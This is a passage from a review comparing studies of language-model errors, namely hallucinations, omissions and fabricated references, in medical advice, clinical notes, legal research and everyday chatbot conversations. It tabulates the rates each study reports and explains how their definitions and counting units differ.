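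*Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of ChatGPT 5.5 and four other chatbots on questions about rectal prolapse. Each question had its own checklist, drawn from clinical guidelines. Two specialists rated 69 of the 75 answers fully accurate, and the median answer covered 91.7% of its checklist. Critical omissions, meaning gaps that could affect when a patient seeks care or which treatment they choose, appeared in 6 of the 50 answers (12%) where the question called for such information, or 8% of all 75 answers. The newer chatbots may well have been more thorough than those in the sedation study, but the fairer checklists must account for part of the difference.

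*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test built from 100 cases in which a family doctor or other generalist had asked a specialist for advice. For each case, physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or higher was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower was an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, leaving out the urine test would be an omission and recommending opioids a commission. An error counted as severe only if all three raters gave the action the most extreme score, 9 or 1.

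Across 20 language models and four specialized medical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, but an evaluator who counted only false or dangerous statements would have given it a perfect score.

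The program that graded the answers was strict, often marking an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The rates therefore describe what could happen if someone treated the answer as a complete plan. Even so, the program's labels agreed with physicians' labels about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

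*IatroBench* (2026) scores six models separately for harm by omission and harm by commission, with higher scores being worse. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission, while Claude Opus scored 0.16 and 0.79. GPT-5.2 was less likely to give harmful advice but left out more of the important information, a difference that a single score would not have shown. A Claude Opus judge produced the main scores, which may partly explain why Claude Opus had the best omission score of the six.

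### How the task changes the mix

Chatbots can also write records for doctors, so their work can be compared directly with people's. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. The table gives the average number of errors per record.

| Type of error | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
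| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| All errors | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models made more errors than the physicians but did not fabricate more. Omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference, so a hospital that checked the models' records only for invented details would miss most of the extra errors.

Other medical tasks produce a different mix. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* classifies 11,909 errors, of which 39.7% were omissions and 16.1% hallucinations. Omissions made up 96.3% of the errors in complex reasoning tasks, while hallucinations made up 64% of those in medical writing tasks. Writing tasks accounted for only 13% of all errors but about half of the hallucinations, so the same models would have appeared much more prone to hallucination in a test with more writing tasks.

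Some tasks need their own error categories. Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, tested five models as coaches for patients preparing for a colonoscopy. Patients must avoid certain foods starting five days before the procedure, so spinach is fine 12 days ahead but not two. They therefore included a category for timing errors. They also marked a reply as incorrect if it added true information that was not in the hospital's instructions, but they calculated a second score that accepted such additions. The stricter score measures faithfulness to the instructions, while the second is closer to factuality.

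They then tried replacing any reply that a judge model considered wrong with advice to contact the clinic. This reduced the number of errors but did not remove all the harmful ones. One likely reason is that the best judge had found only 58% of the faulty replies in a check against expert labels.

The unit of counting matters as much in medicine as elsewhere. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of computer-written clinical notes, and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. If a note had 30 sentences and the errors were independent, a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 36% of notes contained a hallucination. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

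### Legal research

A lawyer who uses a statement from a chatbot has to be able to cite an authority for it, such as a statute or a court decision. A correct statement with the wrong authority is of little use in court. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study first released in 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University therefore judged both whether each answer was correct and whether the authorities it cited supported its main claims.

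| Is the answer correct? | Do its citations support it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accurate |
| Yes | It cites nothing for its main claims | Incomplete |
| Yes | No | Hallucination |
| No | Either way | Hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | Not applicable | Incomplete |

If a tool gives the right deadline for an appeal but links to an unrelated case, an evaluator concerned only with facts would pass the answer, but the Stanford team would call it a hallucination. The team's test also catches authorities that are no longer good law. One tool described a standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022. The case is real and contains the standard, so the citation alone would not have revealed the problem.

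The team asked just over 200 questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of them. Westlaw's research tool, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on about 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, on about 43%. Despite their similar hallucination rates, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more opportunities to contain an error.

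Those rates are out of date because the companies have since replaced the models behind their tools. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI scored three other legal research tools and ChatGPT on accuracy and, separately, on the quality of the authorities they cited. ChatGPT and the legal tools both averaged about 80% for accuracy, but the legal tools scored about six points higher on authorities. This supports the Stanford team's decision to assess the two separately. The results don't show whether the original tools have improved, because Vals AI tested different products with different questions.

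### Invented references

Researchers can check references more objectively than most other claims, because each one either leads to a publication or doesn't. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) used such checks to create a Reference Hallucination Score. They asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical topics, then checked six bibliographic details of each reference and its relevance to the topic. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing had the worst score, 11, and Perplexity scored 7. Elicit and SciSpace, which are built for searching research papers, scored 1. Google's Bard supplied no references.

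Of the 500 references, 33.8% failed on the title and 61.6% failed on relevance. A real paper on the wrong subject also fails on relevance, so the second figure doesn't measure how often references were invented. The overall rates also average over differences between the tools. If Elicit and SciSpace made no title errors, the other three chatbots got more than half of their titles wrong.

Linardon and colleagues found a lower rate in 2025, when they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) matched no real publication. The rate was 6% for depression but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, two conditions with much less research behind them. Of the real references, 45% contained some mistake. Counting both kinds of error, 56% of all references would be faulty, nearly three times the share that were invented.

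Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. These wide ranges probably reflect small numbers, since 18.2% is 2 in 11 and 58.3% is 7 in 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A rate per reference excludes those questions, just as the 2024 percentages excluded Bard because it gave nothing to count.

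Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, suggest using the accuracy of references to measure a chatbot's "inherent degree of misinformation", in the broad sense of false content. Reference accuracy is easy to check and seems a good measure of whether to trust a chatbot's references, but a doubtful one for anything else. A chatbot can correctly state that a treatment works without correctly identifying who published the trial, and in the broadcasters' study the chatbot with the worst sourcing did not have the most factual errors. Annotators also need a reminder to check references. The scientists who judged answers about their own papers needed one.

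### Everyday conversations

Most of these tests used questions written by researchers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead uses people's real conversations with chatbots from between April and August 2023. Its dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 English conversations, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators decided whether each of the 800 answers contained a hallucination and, if so, assigned one of the three categories from *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*.

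| Type of hallucination | Answers | Share of hallucinations | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with facts | 157 | 62.5% | 19.6% |
| Conflicts with the user's input | 85 | 33.9% | 10.6% |
| Conflicts with the chatbot's own earlier words | 9 | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| All types | 251 | 100% | 31.4% |

One fact-conflicting answer denied that an object falling from 100 metres would hit the ground with the energy it took to lift it there. In an input-conflicting answer, a user asked how to make an illegal drug and the chatbot described the drug. Many people would call that answer off-topic, and some might see it as a clumsy refusal. A definition that requires a false claim would exclude true but unresponsive answers like this one, and could lower the overall rate from 31.4% to about 21%.

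The third type may be rare only because each conversation had just two answers, which gave the chatbot little earlier text to contradict. Annotators also had to choose a single category. They labelled a muddled calculation of the price of a bat and ball as a conflict with the chatbot's own words, though a wrong price would also conflict with the facts.

Rates differed widely by subject, as they did in HALoGEN and HalluTruthQA-4K. The rate was 60% for mathematics and for dates and times, 36% for medical questions, 28% for finance, 17% for business emails and zero for jokes. Part of this difference comes from what annotators can check in each subject. An answer about a square root is right or wrong, while a joke contains few claims that could be false. The 24 topics averaged only about 33 answers each, so small differences between them mean little.

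The questions in AuthenHallu are realistic, but its mix of chatbots doesn't reflect what people now use. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, was used in 46% of the conversations, and GPT-4 in about 1%. Ren and colleagues also left out requests for stories and code, which are a large part of ordinary use, because they are difficult to judge objectively. Three annotators agreed moderately on whether an answer contained a hallucination (kappa 0.59), and one person labelled the second half of the collection alone.

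### Isolating the point of failure

Because the text of a wrong answer rarely reveals its cause, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a benchmark from April 2026, tried to separate the possible causes by writing questions that each test one of them. The 9,448 questions fall into four groups:

- **Knowledge errors:** the model may have learned something false or confused two things with the same name. Nearly a quarter of these questions come from TruthfulQA.
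- **Missing knowledge:** the model should lack the answer, because the question concerns recent news, private information or something fictional.
- **Reasoning errors:** the question supplies all the necessary facts, as in a logic puzzle.
- **Instruction errors:** the model must obey a constraint, such as a word limit or a required language.

The table gives the error rates for five of the 24 models, with the average in the last column.

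| Model | Knowledge errors | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 7.9% | 28.3% | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.5% | 14.0% | 54.5% | 23.4% | 29.4% |

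Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are almost level on average, but Gemini followed instructions better and did worse on questions it should not have been able to answer. Wu and colleagues also show why developers might want the separate figures, since training can look successful to a developer who tracks only one type of error while other types increase. When they trained a small Llama model on worked mathematics problems, its error rate in mathematics fell from 95% to 89%, but its rate of instruction errors rose from 35% to 62% and its rate of knowledge errors rose from 43% to 67%.

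The four groups are less distinct than their names suggest. The "missing knowledge" group includes 485 questions from SciQ and PubMedQA, public datasets years older than the models, so many of the answers were probably in the training data. A wrong answer to a TruthfulQA question could come from a false belief or from careless reading. The benchmark helpfully controls what each question requires, but it can't show why a particular answer was wrong.

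Its "hallucination rate" is also unusually broad because it is 100 minus the model's score. An answer in the wrong language therefore counts as a hallucination. For open-ended questions, a judge model gives each answer up to five points, and an answer that earns four counts as 20% hallucinated even if nothing in it is false.

### Rates and definitions side by side

The table lists the main studies by subject. The dates are when researchers collected the answers or, if that is unknown, when they published the study. Several rates are close to 19%, but they measure different things: inaccurate answers, potentially harmful answers and invented references.

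| Study and subject | Models and date | What counts as an error | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, gestational hypertension | GPT-5 and four others, November 2025 | Inaccuracy worse than minor omission or imprecision | Answer | 19% |
| Babun and Oluş, sedation | ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, January 2025 | "Minor confabulation", including incomplete statements | Answer | 93.3% |
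| *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, wrist injuries | ChatGPT 5.5 and three others, 2026 | Clinically inaccurate or misleading statement | Answer | 18.2% |
| BMJ Group, five health topics | ChatGPT and four others, February 2025 | "Highly problematic" advice | Answer | 19.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, rectal prolapse | ChatGPT 5.5 and four others, July 2026 | Critical omission | Answer that needed critical information | 12% |
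| Wu and colleagues, specialist medical advice | 24 systems, 2026 | Potentially severe harm by omission or commission | Case | 2.9–24.6% |
| Magesh and colleagues, law | Three legal research tools, 2024 | Incorrect, or not supported by the cited authority | Answer | 17–33% |
| Aljamaan and Malki, medical references | Five chatbots, 2024 | Failed check of the title | Reference | 33.8% |
| Linardon and colleagues, mental health references | GPT-4o, 2025 | No such publication | Reference | 19.9% |
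| *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* | ChatGPT-5.2, 2026 | Fabricated reference | Reference | 18.2–50.0% |
| Ren and colleagues, everyday conversations | 25 models, mostly small, 2023 | Conflict with facts, the user's input or earlier text | Answer | 31.4% |
| Wu and colleagues, diagnostic test | 24 models, 2026 | Any lost points on four groups of questions | Average of four group rates | 13.9–32.0% |
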